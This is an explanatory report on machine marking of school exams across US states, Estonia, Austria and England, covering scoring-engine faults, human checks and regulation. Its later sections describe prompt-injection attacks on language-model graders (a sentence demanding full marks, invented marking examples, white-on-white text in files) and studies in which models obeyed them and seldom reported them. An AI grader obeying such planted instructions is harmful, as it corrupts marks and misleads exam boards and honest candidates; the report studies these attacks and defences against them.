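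The state can find marks that are too low without waiting for anyone to pay for a rescore. *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (Menchaca, 2026) describes an annual review in which experts checked very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, on more than 1.6 million tests. About 27,200 pupils gained credit, roughly twice the number of scores raised through rescore requests that year. The engine does not mark those answers, so the figure does not measure the engine's accuracy and does not belong in the rescoring totals.

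### Nobody appeals a mark that is too high

Pupils have no reason to appeal an undeserved high mark. Texas schools have no reason to either, because high marks help their ratings, and a rescore could not lower the mark anyway. The 64,489 rescore requests could therefore have revealed thousands of undeserved low marks but almost no high marks gained by gaming the scoring system.

The random sample is the best existing chance of catching gaming in Texas, because it includes answers that nobody has complained about. Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 eighth graders who wrote an essay in 2024 had used a trick that added four points to their score for ideas, which is out of six. About 91 of their essays would have been in the random sample, where a human would have given them the mark they deserved. The other 909 students would have kept the extra points unless a flag or a low estimate sent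 their essays to a human.

The 91 gamed essays would hardly have changed the agency's statistics. They would have lowered kappa for ideas in eighth grade, which was 0.90, by about 0.005 and raised the engine's average mark by about a hundredth of a point. Someone looking for essays that the engine had marked far above the humans would have been more likely to find the gamed ones, but these would have been mixed in with about 2,900 others in that sample on which the engine and the humans already differed by at least two points.

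Retraining might help a little. Cambium would have used some of the 91 essays, with their low human marks, to update the engine, which could then have learned to give essays that used the trick lower scores. The medical examiners' engine improved this way, but its developers trained it on hundreds or thousands of examples of each trick. Cambium used about a fifth of the eighth-grade sample for retraining and testing in 2024, so its engine would have been trained on fewer than 20 of these essays.

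## Massachusetts, New Jersey and other US states: faults found after use

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, read pupils' essays from the state test, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and noticed that some didn't match their scores. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, marked three of the essays again. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it 6.

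The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) later said that the fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, in 145 districts. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* notes that DESE gave these figures after the television station NBC10 reported the story. DESE also said the fault affected an average of one or two pupils per affected district, which can't be right, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

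In its statement, DESE blamed a temporary "technical issue" that ended in early August, but did not explain what the engine had done wrong or whether most of the wrong scores were too low. The AI company ClassCloud reports in a newsletter for school districts that Crocker-Roberge read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken points off pupils who quoted the passage without quotation marks. This is weak evidence, since Boston.com reports nothing similar. If this is true, the engine may have learned to mark such essays wrongly, which would be a different problem from a temporary fault.

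### Correcting the scores

After DESE learned of the fault, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE says the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches was also checked a second time. It did not say whether humans or the engine did the rescoring, or how Cognia knew it had found every wrong score. Families usually get full reports in the fall, so most of them probably never saw the wrong scores.

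The teacher's report depended partly on luck. Massachusetts DESE accepted reports of errors only from 6 to 11 August that year, although Boston.com describes mid-July as within the reporting period. Cognia (2025) told schools to wait until the August window to report discrepancies, such as wrong student numbers, absences and transfers. A teacher reading that list might not have realised a badly marked essay counted. Massachusetts DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* lists a window of the same length for 2026, from 5 to 10 August.

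Teachers can also check only the essays and scores they are shown. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests under licence, and its schools' early results include pupils' essays and scores for questions that the state releases. Teachers would find it much harder to notice a fault on an unreleased question.

### What the state's own checks covered

Massachusetts tested automated scoring before adopting it. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) describes a study in which an engine rescored almost 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests. The engine met the state's criteria for consistency and accuracy on nearly all measures, and the state also looked at results for different groups of pupils. The study used ordinary answers that humans had already marked, so it could not reveal a fault that appeared years later in live use.

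According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a human and an engine both mark every tenth-grade essay on live tests, while in grades 3 to 8 the engine marks first and humans also mark 10% of the essays as a check. If that 10% were a random sample, it would have included about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores.

The essays that humans marked may not have been a random sample. Massachusetts and Rhode Island pool their pupils' answers for scoring, and the *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), by Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education, describes the process. The engine was Project Essay Grade, from the American company Measurement Incorporated. Humans marked the 10% of essays on which the engine was least confident, along with almost all flagged essays. According to the report, this process produced no pairs of human and machine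 scores for the same essay.

That is hard to reconcile with DESE's account of humans checking the engine's scores. If Massachusetts essays went through the process described for Rhode Island, nobody had the data to compare human and engine scores during live marking. Human markers would have seen a wrongly scored essay only if the engine flagged it or reported low confidence in its score.

The flags sent an essay to a human if the engine timed out, had an internal error or received an unknown question number. But if an essay's text was missing, the system labelled it blank and no human saw it. A good essay could therefore get a zero that no human checked if its text was lost between the pupil's computer and the engine. This might explain the third Lowell essay, though not the two that were off by only one or two points. DESE has not said that any text was lost.

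### How to find one bad score in 500

Agreement statistics would probably have missed the fault even if humans had marked a proper random sample. Suppose each faulty essay lost three of its seven points, and that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The fault would lower the average score by

$$\frac{1{,}400}{750{,}000} \times 3 \approx 0.006 \text{ points}$$

This is about 0.004 standard deviations, while Measurement Incorporated's limit for the gap between average human and engine scores was 0.15. Quadratic weighted kappa would also fall by only about 0.004. A model could pass with a kappa up to 0.10 below the kappa between two human scorers, and one eighth-grade model passed at 0.094 below. Those limits applied before the tests, on roughly 300 essays per question, but checking them again during live marking would not have caught the fault.

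As with gamed essays in Texas, checking individual essays for large gaps between the human and engine scores would have worked better. The two scores would rarely differ by as much as six points, so a supervisor who sorted the sample by gap size would have found essays like the one from Lowell near the top.

Planting essays with known scores among the real ones would have required no extra human marking. If the fault struck one essay in 536 at random, the chance that at least one of *n* planted essays would reveal it is

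$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{536}\right)^n$$

With 1,600 planted essays, that chance is about 95%. If the fault was concentrated in one short period, the planted essays would have to be spread over the whole marking season. They would also have to enter the system where pupils' essays do, because essays planted directly in the engine would not reveal text lost before reaching it.

Measurement Incorporated planted answers with known scores among those it sent to human markers, at a rate of 5%, and removed markers who kept getting them wrong. The technical report describes no such check on the engine during live marking, although the company already had suitable essays. It had set aside about 2,900 human-marked essays on ten questions to test its models, and it knew the engine's score for each.

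Another simple test is to score every essay twice. An engine of this kind should always give the same essay the same score, so rescoring all 750,000 essays after the season would expose most temporary faults. It would not expose a systematic scoring error, which would produce the same wrong score both times, and it would not restore missing text.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having humans check only 10% of essays may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. More human marking would catch more errors, but only if someone compares the scores essay by essay. Planted essays would be a much cheaper way to find this kind of fault.

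### New Jersey's adaptive tests

In spring 2026, New Jersey introduced tests in which each pupil's questions depend on their earlier answers. Cambium, which runs the Texas engine, developed them under a two-year contract worth $58.7 million. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, Cambium expected humans to mark 25% of the written answers. The plan was to train the engine on human scores from practice tests the previous autumn. Measurement Incorporated would supply the human markers.

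The state had already made most of the move from people to machines that the announcement seemed to describe. Around 2016, it began having a human and an engine mark each piece of writing, with a second human if they disagreed widely. It later relied more on the engine, and in 2025 about 90% of essays on the state tests and high school exit exams had no human marker. If Cambium's estimate was right, the share marked by humans has since gone up.

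Steve Beatty, president of the New Jersey Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, wanted trained educators to do the marking. He worried that a pupil might fail and only later learn that the computer had made a mistake. He argued that if the state kept using the engine, a human should check the writing of any pupil who failed.

Having humans check the writing of pupils who fail would catch some of the most harmful errors, but it could be expensive. Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026) reports the first results of the new tests. If "failing" meant missing the reading standard, humans would have to check the writing of more than half of third graders. Checking only pupils who fail the exit exam would be more practical. Neither approach would find scores that were too high.

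The state's education department replied that humans would review unusual and borderline answers, and that regular checks would make sure the engine's scores matched human ones. Massachusetts had also promised regular human checks. The department also stressed that Cambium's engine does not use generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. That rules out some problems, such as a language model following instructions hidden in an essay, but not padding, memorised text or a technical fault.

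Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consulting firm, was comfortable with machines scoring only about 80% of writing, because the systems still need human backup. The Massachusetts fault suggests that which essays humans score matters at least as much as the percentage.

### What the contracts ask for

Public descriptions of these contracts cover speed and cost in much more detail than attempts to trick the scoring engine. In *Update on MCAS Contract*, Johnston (2024) told the Massachusetts board about a five-year, $179.6 million agreement with Cognia that was meant to deliver faster results through "increased use of automated scoring". State officials had watched three bidders demonstrate their systems, and those sessions would have been a good opportunity to test the systems with nonsense essays. Johnston's summary doesn't mention a gaming test or an outside audit.

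Government Technology's account of Cambium's New Jersey proposal doesn't mention them either. The full contracts may contain requirements that these short accounts leave out, so the omission is only weak evidence. But neither state has pointed to such a test when answering public concerns about its engine.

Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education describe Project Essay Grade's models as "reasonably robust to gaming attempts" because Measurement Incorporated trains a separate model for each question and each quality of writing. Separate models could stop a trick learned on one question from working on the next. However, all the models use the same 850 or so measurements, including simple ones such as word count, so padding might raise scores on many questions at once. The report describes how the company validated the models but mentions no attempt to game them.

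### Florida and New Hampshire

In Florida, fooling the engine can now raise a pupil's final score because the state has changed how it uses the engine. Until 2022, according to an opinion piece in the student newspaper Eagle Eye News, the state used the engine's score only to check the human one. If the two differed greatly, another human scored the essay, as on the GRE in 2014. On the newer writing exam, the engine's score stands unless the engine has low confidence in it, which was the case for fewer than half the essays in a random sample.

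The newspaper also complains that Florida said only that the engine was trained on a "large" set of essays. The exact number would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the engine handles gamed answers.

New Hampshire went back to human marking in 2024 because it had introduced new writing questions that Cambium's engine had not been trained to score. Gibson reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* that humans would mark all the essays for the first time in at least five years. The state planned to do this for only one year and to use the human scores to train the engine.

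That approach costs more than training on essays from a trial, but the training essays come from pupils taking the real test, so they may include some attempts to game the scoring that the engine can learn from.

### How many states use scoring engines

Gibson reported that hybrid scoring was becoming more common across the country, but gave no number of states. The best-documented cases provide a minimum.

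| State | Period described | Answers that go to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Spring 2024 | 28% of written answers |
| Massachusetts | 2025 | 10% of essays in grades 3–8, all in grade 10 |
| Rhode Island | 2025 | The 10% with the lowest confidence, plus flagged essays |
| New Jersey | 2026 | About 25% expected |
| Florida | Since 2022 | Those with low confidence, fewer than half in a sample |
| New Hampshire | Before and after the 2024 pause | Usually 15–25% of essays |

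New Hampshire was only planning to return to the engine when Gibson wrote. California is probably a seventh state, since its Department of Education's 2025 technical report has a section on automated scoring. The total is likely to be higher. Cambium supplies four of the six states in the table (Texas, New Jersey, Florida and New Hampshire), so a fault or a successful trick in one state could also matter in others.

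## Language models as examiners: Estonia's trial and the prompt injection tests

Unlike the scoring engines in the American states, a prompted language model doesn't need to be trained on human-marked answers. This makes it attractive to a small country with few markers and little commercial software in its own language. Estonian has about 900,000 native speakers. Estonia plans to move its national school-leaving exams onto computers, starting with the ninth-grade exam in 2027.

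*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on essays from a trial run of the digital exams in spring 2024. The state agency that runs the exams supplied 781 essays from ninth grade, the last year of basic school, and 764 from twelfth grade, the last year of upper secondary school. Two assessors had marked each essay. The researchers kept submissions that contained only a title, a few words or a poem.

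Human markers of the real twelfth-grade exam don't always agree. Two of them read each essay without seeing each other's mark. The pupil gets the average unless the marks differ by more than 30%, in which case a third marker reads the essay. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays went to a third marker. Pupils appealed 96 marks that year, and 60% of the appeals raised the score.

### Nine marks for each essay

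The Estonian mark scheme has nine criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a total of 27. Four concern content and structure, two concern vocabulary and sentence structure, and three concern spelling, punctuation and layout. Some need a lot of judgement, such as whether the title is "captivating". Others require the marker to count errors without counting the same type twice. (The real exams give the criteria different weights, which the researchers left out.)

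The researchers sent each essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion, so that one judgement would not affect another. They gave the model no marked examples and required it to explain its reasoning before giving a mark. Marking all the ninth-grade essays this way with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

| Exam | Model | Average mark compared with humans | Average error | Totals in human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
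| 9th grade | GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9th grade | o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9th grade | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9th grade | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9th grade | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12th grade | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th grade | GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |
| 12th grade | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

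Karjus and colleagues treated the average of the two human marks as correct. On nearly every ninth-grade criterion, the models' marks were within one point of that average, out of three, and on vocabulary they were about as close to it as the human markers' own marks. This comparison favours the human markers, because each of their marks makes up half of the average. If markers' errors are independent, a third human marker of the same quality would typically be about 1.7 times as far from that average as the first two.

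The last column of the table favors the models instead. The researchers set the bottom of the human range by adding up the lower of the two markers' marks on each criterion, and the top by adding up the higher. If one marker gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6. Even so, GPT-4.1's total fell outside the human range on almost two-thirds of twelfth-grade essays. This contradicts the statement in Karjus and colleagues' conclusion that the models always stayed within that range.

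GPT-4.1's main fault on the twelfth-grade essays was leniency, which an exam board could correct by subtracting a few points from every total. But it was much less lenient on the ninth-grade essays, so the board would need a sample of human-marked essays from each exam to work out the correction.

The researchers also built a feature-based engine that used 108 measurements of vocabulary, grammar and errors to score the five criteria on language and layout. It did about as well as the language models or better, especially on punctuation and spelling. Part of its advantage came from being able to give decimal marks, while the language models could give only whole marks.

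An Austrian study had much worse results with weaker models. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 101 school-leaving exams in German, which teachers grade from 1 to 5. Mixtral 8x7b gave nearly everyone a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 32b and Qwen3 30b also had serious problems. Llama 3.3 70b did best, but with only the mark scheme it matched the human's final grade on 20.8% of exams, about as often as picking a grade at random. Examples and better prompts raised that to 32.8% at most. Only one human had graded each exam, so the study can't show how often a second human would have agreed.

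### Full marks for the machine's own essays

Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays, giving it the mark scheme rewritten as advice. GPT-4.1 then marked the essays using the stricter prompt, and gave 19 of them the full 27 marks and one of them 26. Pupils' essays marked with the same prompt averaged 18.2. Among 764 essays, one human marker had awarded full marks seven times and the other twice.

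No human marked the 20 essays, so they may have been excellent, or GPT-4.1 may have given them high marks because they were in its own style. Either way, a pupil who guessed the topic could gain marks by memorising one, as with e-rater.

### One added sentence

The researchers then tested prompt injection, in which an answer contains text that a language model treats as an instruction instead of as material to be marked. They took 100 random ninth-grade essays and added a sentence to each that told the model to ignore its marking instructions and give the highest mark. When GPT-4.1 marked the essays again, every essay gained at least 2 points, with an average gain of 6.43 and a maximum of 16.

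GPT-4.1 gave ninth-grade essays about 17.8 points on average, so a typical essay had room to gain about nine. Adding the sentence raised the score by roughly 70% of that. Karjus and colleagues stress that this was not a systematic test. They tried one sentence on one model, and their prompt included no warning about instructions in the essay.

The attack works because a language model receives the examiner's instructions and the candidate's answer as one sequence of text. The marking software can put quotation marks or headings around the answer, but these are also text, and nothing in the model's design stops it from following instructions in the answer. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model has to infer from context whose instructions it is reading, so it may follow a sentence in an essay that sounds enough like the examiner. E-rater doesn't have this problem because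 it only measures features of the essay, such as length and number of errors, and it would measure a demand for full marks like any other sentence.

Developers can also train models to rank instructions by source, so that instructions from the company running the software outrank any in a document. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that such training made a version of GPT-5 mini more resistant to injection. The training can help only if the marking software labels which parts of the input are instructions and which are the essay. In the Estonian trial, the model received the mark scheme and the essay in a single input.

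### Three attacks and two defences

In June 2026, Li, Filippov and colleagues published a much larger test in *Important** You should give me full credits!*. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed a student who submits once, sees only the final mark and knows nothing about the question, the mark scheme or the model. The student therefore has to prepare text that works on any question.

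They tried three kinds of attack on five models:

- instructions written by hand, for example to replace the mark scheme or to play a different role
- instructions that another language model wrote and kept revising to get higher marks on practice questions
- 32 invented examples of marking, in which other students' answers all got full marks and praise, however bad they were

Averaged over all models, subjects and attacks, the added text raised the mark 56.9% of the time. This counts any increase, however small, and marks can rise between runs without an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave higher marks to about 5% of answers with handwritten instructions, but its average mark fell in two of the four subjects, so those increases may have been due to chance. Other models clearly followed the instructions. Gemini 3 Flash's average mark rose by 20% to 76% of the available range, depending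 on the subject.

The revised instructions generally worked less well than the handwritten ones. Li and colleagues think this is because a mark alone gives the attacking model no information about why an attempt failed. If they are right, an exam board that publishes detailed automatic feedback on practice tests makes attacks easier to develop.

The researchers tested two defences: a warning in the marking prompt and a guard model, which is a separate model that first checks each answer for injected text. The table shows how often the mark still rose, with PIGuard, the best guard model. The first column is a simple average over the four subjects.

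| Model | Handwritten instruction, no defence | Same, with warning | Same, with guard | Invented examples, with warning | Same, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

A warning alone was a weak defence for every model except Claude, and the invented examples often worked even on Claude. The warning's position in the prompt seems to matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer, saying that what followed was only data, halved the model's attention to the injected text, while warnings after the answer reduced it by about 30%.

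The guard did much better, but its columns show the results if every answer it catches then gets the mark it would have had without the added text. An exam board would have to arrange that, probably by sending those answers to a human. Guards also tend to recognise the attacks they were trained on. A second guard model caught 96% of the answers with handwritten instructions but only 3% of those with invented examples.

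PIGuard's published figures for handwritten instructions imply that it wrongly flagged between three and four of every thousand honest answers. If it had checked the 7,672 essays in Estonia's 2024 exam, and one pupil in a thousand had tried such an instruction, it would have caught about seven cheats and flagged about 28 honest pupils. Humans could easily read those 35 essays, but an automatic zero like the one Pearson used would have given the honest pupils zeros too.

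Adding a warning changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1%, but other additions to a prompt can do far more damage. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* describes a short introduction telling the model to be a strict grader. On a computer-science exam, it made 14 of 17 open-weight models too inaccurate to use, and three of them stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the problem. On a machine-learning exam, the same introduction made ten models worse and improved seven that had been too generous. An exam board that adds a defence to its prompt therefore has to test ordinary marking again.

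### Stronger models

Li and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive models, and larger ones resist prompt injection better. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, ran about 40,000 grading trials at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. They used 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers and inserted either a sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks at the beginning, middle or end.

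The injected paragraph raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all of the vulnerability was in Gemini, which gave the longer papers more than ten extra points when the paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, added nearly 20 points on average, not far below the 24% of the scale that GPT-4.1 added in Estonia.

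The most recent comparison, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026), asked models which of two answers was better, then added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the worse one. When the models were allowed to reason first, the note reversed 0.4% of correct choices by Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.1% by GPT-5.6. It reversed 2.3% for both GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

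The leading models did very well, though their task, choosing the better answer, was easier to defend than marking. If the note had raised a bad answer from 1 to 3 out of 5 while the good answer stayed at 4, the model would still have chosen the good answer and the attack would have counted as a failure.

Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", a new and cheap type that answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of their correct choices, depending on the model. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was among the five most accurate. An exam board that chose it for its accuracy would make the same mistake as one that chose between the two short-answer engines Ding and colleagues compared on kappa alone.

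Developers are trying to make their models resist prompt injection. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had easily beaten its earlier models. The Decoder reports a general test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None of these tests of recent models used exam scripts. Exams give attackers an unusual advantage if the board marks with a model that anyone can rent, because a tutor can spend months testing attacks on it and sell the ones that work.

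### Would a human notice?

Karjus and colleagues want models to mark essays only with human oversight. Experts first mark a sample of essays, and the exam board uses this sample to choose the best model or older software for each criterion. The chosen systems then mark every essay. Humans check the results and correct any general leniency or harshness, and a human decides the final mark.

They suggest two ways to organise the checking. In one, a human and a machine each mark every essay, and a moderator settles large differences. The human would probably see an injected sentence and report it. If the human missed it, comparing the two marks might not reveal it. If Estonia applied its 30% rule to the 27-point scale, the moderator would step in only when the marks differed by more than 8.1 points, and the added sentence raised marks by an average of 6.43. If the pupil then got the average of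 the two marks, half the gain would remain.

In the other arrangement, the machine marks first and humans focus on borderline essays, disagreements and anything suspicious. This saves more work but is riskier. If a prompt injection raises a weak essay's score to 24 points, the essay is no longer borderline, so a human may never read it unless another check flags it.

The marking model is unlikely to report an injected instruction. In the Wharton trials, the three stronger models mentioned one in only 1.4% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5, which almost never followed such instructions, did so in 0.1%. An exam board using it might not know how many candidates had tried to manipulate their marks. The model's explanations are more useful for detecting attacks that have worked. Li and colleagues found that models often wrote that they were following an updated instruction, and software could search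 for such statements.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of machine marking in law exams, concludes that no language model marking against a mark scheme is yet robust to manipulation. This conclusion rests partly on Li and colleagues' 56.9%, so it may be too pessimistic about the best models of late 2026. The review recommends that an examiner read every script and treat the model's marks as proposals. This is still sensible for exams with a few hundred long scripts, but it removes most of the saving from machine marking in an exam with hundreds of thousands.

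### Padding, misspellings and the wrong question

Candidates can also try older tricks that don't involve writing instructions to the examiner. Walsh and Ivan's test of their own engine, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 series, suggests that some of these no longer work. Repeating the whole answer lowered the mark, and restating the scenario didn't change it. They contrast this with an earlier engine, built on an older kind of neural network, which added 0.93 marks on a six-point scale when an answer appeared twice.

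The design probably helped, in addition to the model. GPT-5 checks the answer for particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to settle a conflict, and an ordinary statistical formula turns its findings into a mark. Repeating a suggestion doesn't count as a new behaviour. The design might also make an instruction to give full marks less effective, since the language model doesn't set the mark, but Walsh and Ivan didn't test that.

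They did test spelling, which this exam is not meant to measure. They changed letters at random and found almost no effect on scores until about a third of the characters were wrong, when a human can barely read the text. An honest candidate is therefore unlikely to lose many marks for bad spelling with this engine.

Writing style had a small effect. GPT-5 mini rewrote the 545 answers at different reading levels, with the aim of keeping their meaning. The average mark rose from 2.89 for the simplest version, at about third-grade level, to 3.22 for the most complex, at about first-year university level. Walsh and Ivan call these effects very small or negligible. A third of a mark on a five-point scale could still matter to someone near a cut-off. However, the simplest answers were also shorter and may have lost some content.

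The results for off-topic answers are only partly reassuring. When the researchers matched answers with the wrong questions, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 if the new question tested a different skill. If it tested the same skill, the average fell only to 2.38, and only 13% of answers got the minimum score of 1. A candidate could therefore memorise one good answer about collaboration, use it for any question on that skill, and probably score well above the minimum. This tactic is similar to the use of templates in the Pearson Test of English, and a language model that looks for signs of a skill may be especially vulnerable to it.

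All this evidence concerns one engine and a low-stakes test, with answers that averaged 54 words and were mostly by native speakers of English.

### Typed answers, handwriting and files

How easily a candidate can use prompt injection depends a lot on how the answer reaches the model. In a supervised exam with a plain text box, candidates have to memorise the injected text and type it, and it is visible to anyone who opens the answer. A sentence like the one in the Estonian test is easy to memorise, but the 32 invented examples would usually take far more time and space than an exam allows. A word limit that the software enforces before marking would therefore stop the attack that worked best on Claude.

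Handwriting is harder for the model to read, which protects the exam a little but causes other problems. Kubesch and colleagues had to leave out 44 handwritten exams because their software couldn't read the scans. They had also received the typed exams as scans, and some of the models treated scanning errors in these as the pupils' mistakes. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that first checks which questions a student has answered, so that the model can't award points for a blank space.

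Schaus and Ronval showed that Gemini 3.8 Flash could mark Belgian maths papers directly from images. A model that can read a candidate's handwritten working can also read an instruction in the margin, so bad handwriting won't protect an exam from prompt injection for long. The injection tests described here all used typed text, so they don't show how often a handwritten instruction would work. A human marker could at least see an instruction written in ink.

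Coursework files pose the greatest risk of prompt injection. A student can write instructions in white text on a white page, which the model reads but a teacher doesn't see. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) found that such text in PDF files could make models of the time give plainly wrong answers to simple questions. The student also has weeks to prepare, can test the file on public models, and can fit a long attack into it.

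Some job applicants already hide instructions for AI in their résumés. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that at least 1% of 200,000 résumés on a hiring platform contained them. Students have a similar motive and could hide instructions using the same word processors.

Marking software that opens files with a separate tool may add to the risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content. An exam board can remove most hidden text by giving the model only an image of each page as a person would see it. It could also check the original file for words that don't appear in the image. Finding any would be a good reason to call the student in.

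## England, Australia and New Zealand: three decisions on who may mark

In England, Ofqual does not let AI be the sole marker of students' work, so a candidate who tricked a scoring engine should still have to convince a person. Australia's education ministers decided against machine marking for their national writing test. But New Zealand now uses an engine to mark a writing test that students need for their school qualifications.

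### Ofqual's rule

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that issue qualifications. It told them that using AI as a sole marker did not comply with its regulations, and gave two reasons (Ofqual, 2024).

One reason is that the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software therefore cannot be an assessor, however accurate it is. Gateway, an awarding organisation, says the rule also covers work marked by schools and colleges.

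The other reason is precaution. Ofqual thinks that bias, mistakes and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair, and it wants more evidence before it takes that risk. Some 240 organisations award about 11 million certificates a year in England, so a mistake could affect many of them. Better evidence could remove this objection, but the definition of an assessor would still apply until Ofqual changed it.

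The ban depends on what counts as AI. Ofqual follows the government's description of AI as "adaptive" and "autonomous". As an example of a system that is not AI, it gives computer marking in which human experts clearly set the rules and the software cannot go beyond them. Edgenuity's keyword rule seems to fit that example, yet a 12-year-old learned to beat it within days. Because the ban applies according to how an engine works, it may not cover some of the engines that are easiest to trick.

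The word "sole" is also ambiguous. In PTE Academic, which Ofqual regulates, Pearson's engine alone still marks pronunciation and fluency. Presumably this complies because humans now help to mark the content of the same answers, but the policy does not specify how much of a mark must come from a person. Williamson at one point describes the rule as covering AI as a "sole or primary marker". That stricter version would rule out hybrid scoring like Texas's, in which humans never see 72% of the answers.

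Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, repeats Ofqual's assurance that its approach "remains the same", but the emphasis has shifted. In its summary of the new version, Ofqual promises to enable "safe AI driven innovation and growth" and keep its rules proportionate, as well as continuing to manage risks. The business secretary has also joined the ministers who asked for the paper.

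RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* gives a supplier's view. RM is adding AI marking to its assessment platform and reports that some countries want to adopt such marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

### Why agreement with humans is not enough

In Ofqual's working paper of January 2026, Williamson asks what evidence would justify AI marking if the rules allowed it, and argues that agreement with human markers would not be enough. The paper does not change policy.

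An exam board could claim that its engine predicts the mark a human would give, that it judges some qualities better than humans and others worse, that it does exactly what humans do, or that it marks better than they do. Agreement statistics support only the first claim. They can't show how the engine arrived at its marks, and agreement with human markers can't show that the engine is better than they are.

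Good language and good reasoning tend to go together in human writing, as Hao says of e-rater, so an engine that measured only grammar could predict marks for argument quality fairly well.

When two humans give different marks, the usual explanation is that each has their own marking habits. But an engine can differ from humans in the same direction every time, for example by being harsher on spelling. A group of candidates that makes more spelling mistakes then loses more marks, while the average for all candidates may barely change.

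Human markers may judge a skill badly, and an engine that copies them perfectly will then judge it badly too. A good result also goes out of date as the curriculum, the teaching and the candidates change.

England has a further problem, because Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer. Williamson points out that nobody could tell from a neural network's design whether it was basing a mark on only the first half of an answer. Asking a language model to explain its mark would not settle this, since the explanation may not match how it produced the mark. An auditor could find out more by replacing the second half of some good answers with nonsense and checking whether the marks fell.

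### What each use of AI would have to prove

Williamson would want more evidence the more an exam matters and the more the engine's mark counts in the result. An engine that marks alone needs the most evidence, including evidence that what it measures closely matches the skill being tested. The table summarises the paper's comments on arrangements that rely less on the engine.

| Arrangement | What the exam board would have to show or decide |
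|---|---|
| AI marks, humans check a sample | That the marks are valid, reliable and unbiased, although experts have not agreed how much evidence is enough |
| AI marks most answers, humans mark flagged ones | That the flags find the right answers in every group of candidates, and that it is fair to mark some answers differently |
| AI marks, a human reviews every mark | That the reviewers do more than approve what they see, in return for no saving of time |
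| Human and AI mark separately, large gaps go to a reviewer | That the reviewer can weigh the two marks properly, and that the gaps do not affect some groups more than others |
| AI marks some qualities, humans mark others | That the combined mark does not reward the same thing twice |

Williamson also asks what should happen when a human check finds a wrong mark that nobody can explain. The exam board might have to have humans re-mark every answer, because it would not know which others were wrong. If it could explain the fault, it could re-mark only the affected answers, but it would then have marked some candidates' work to a slightly different standard.

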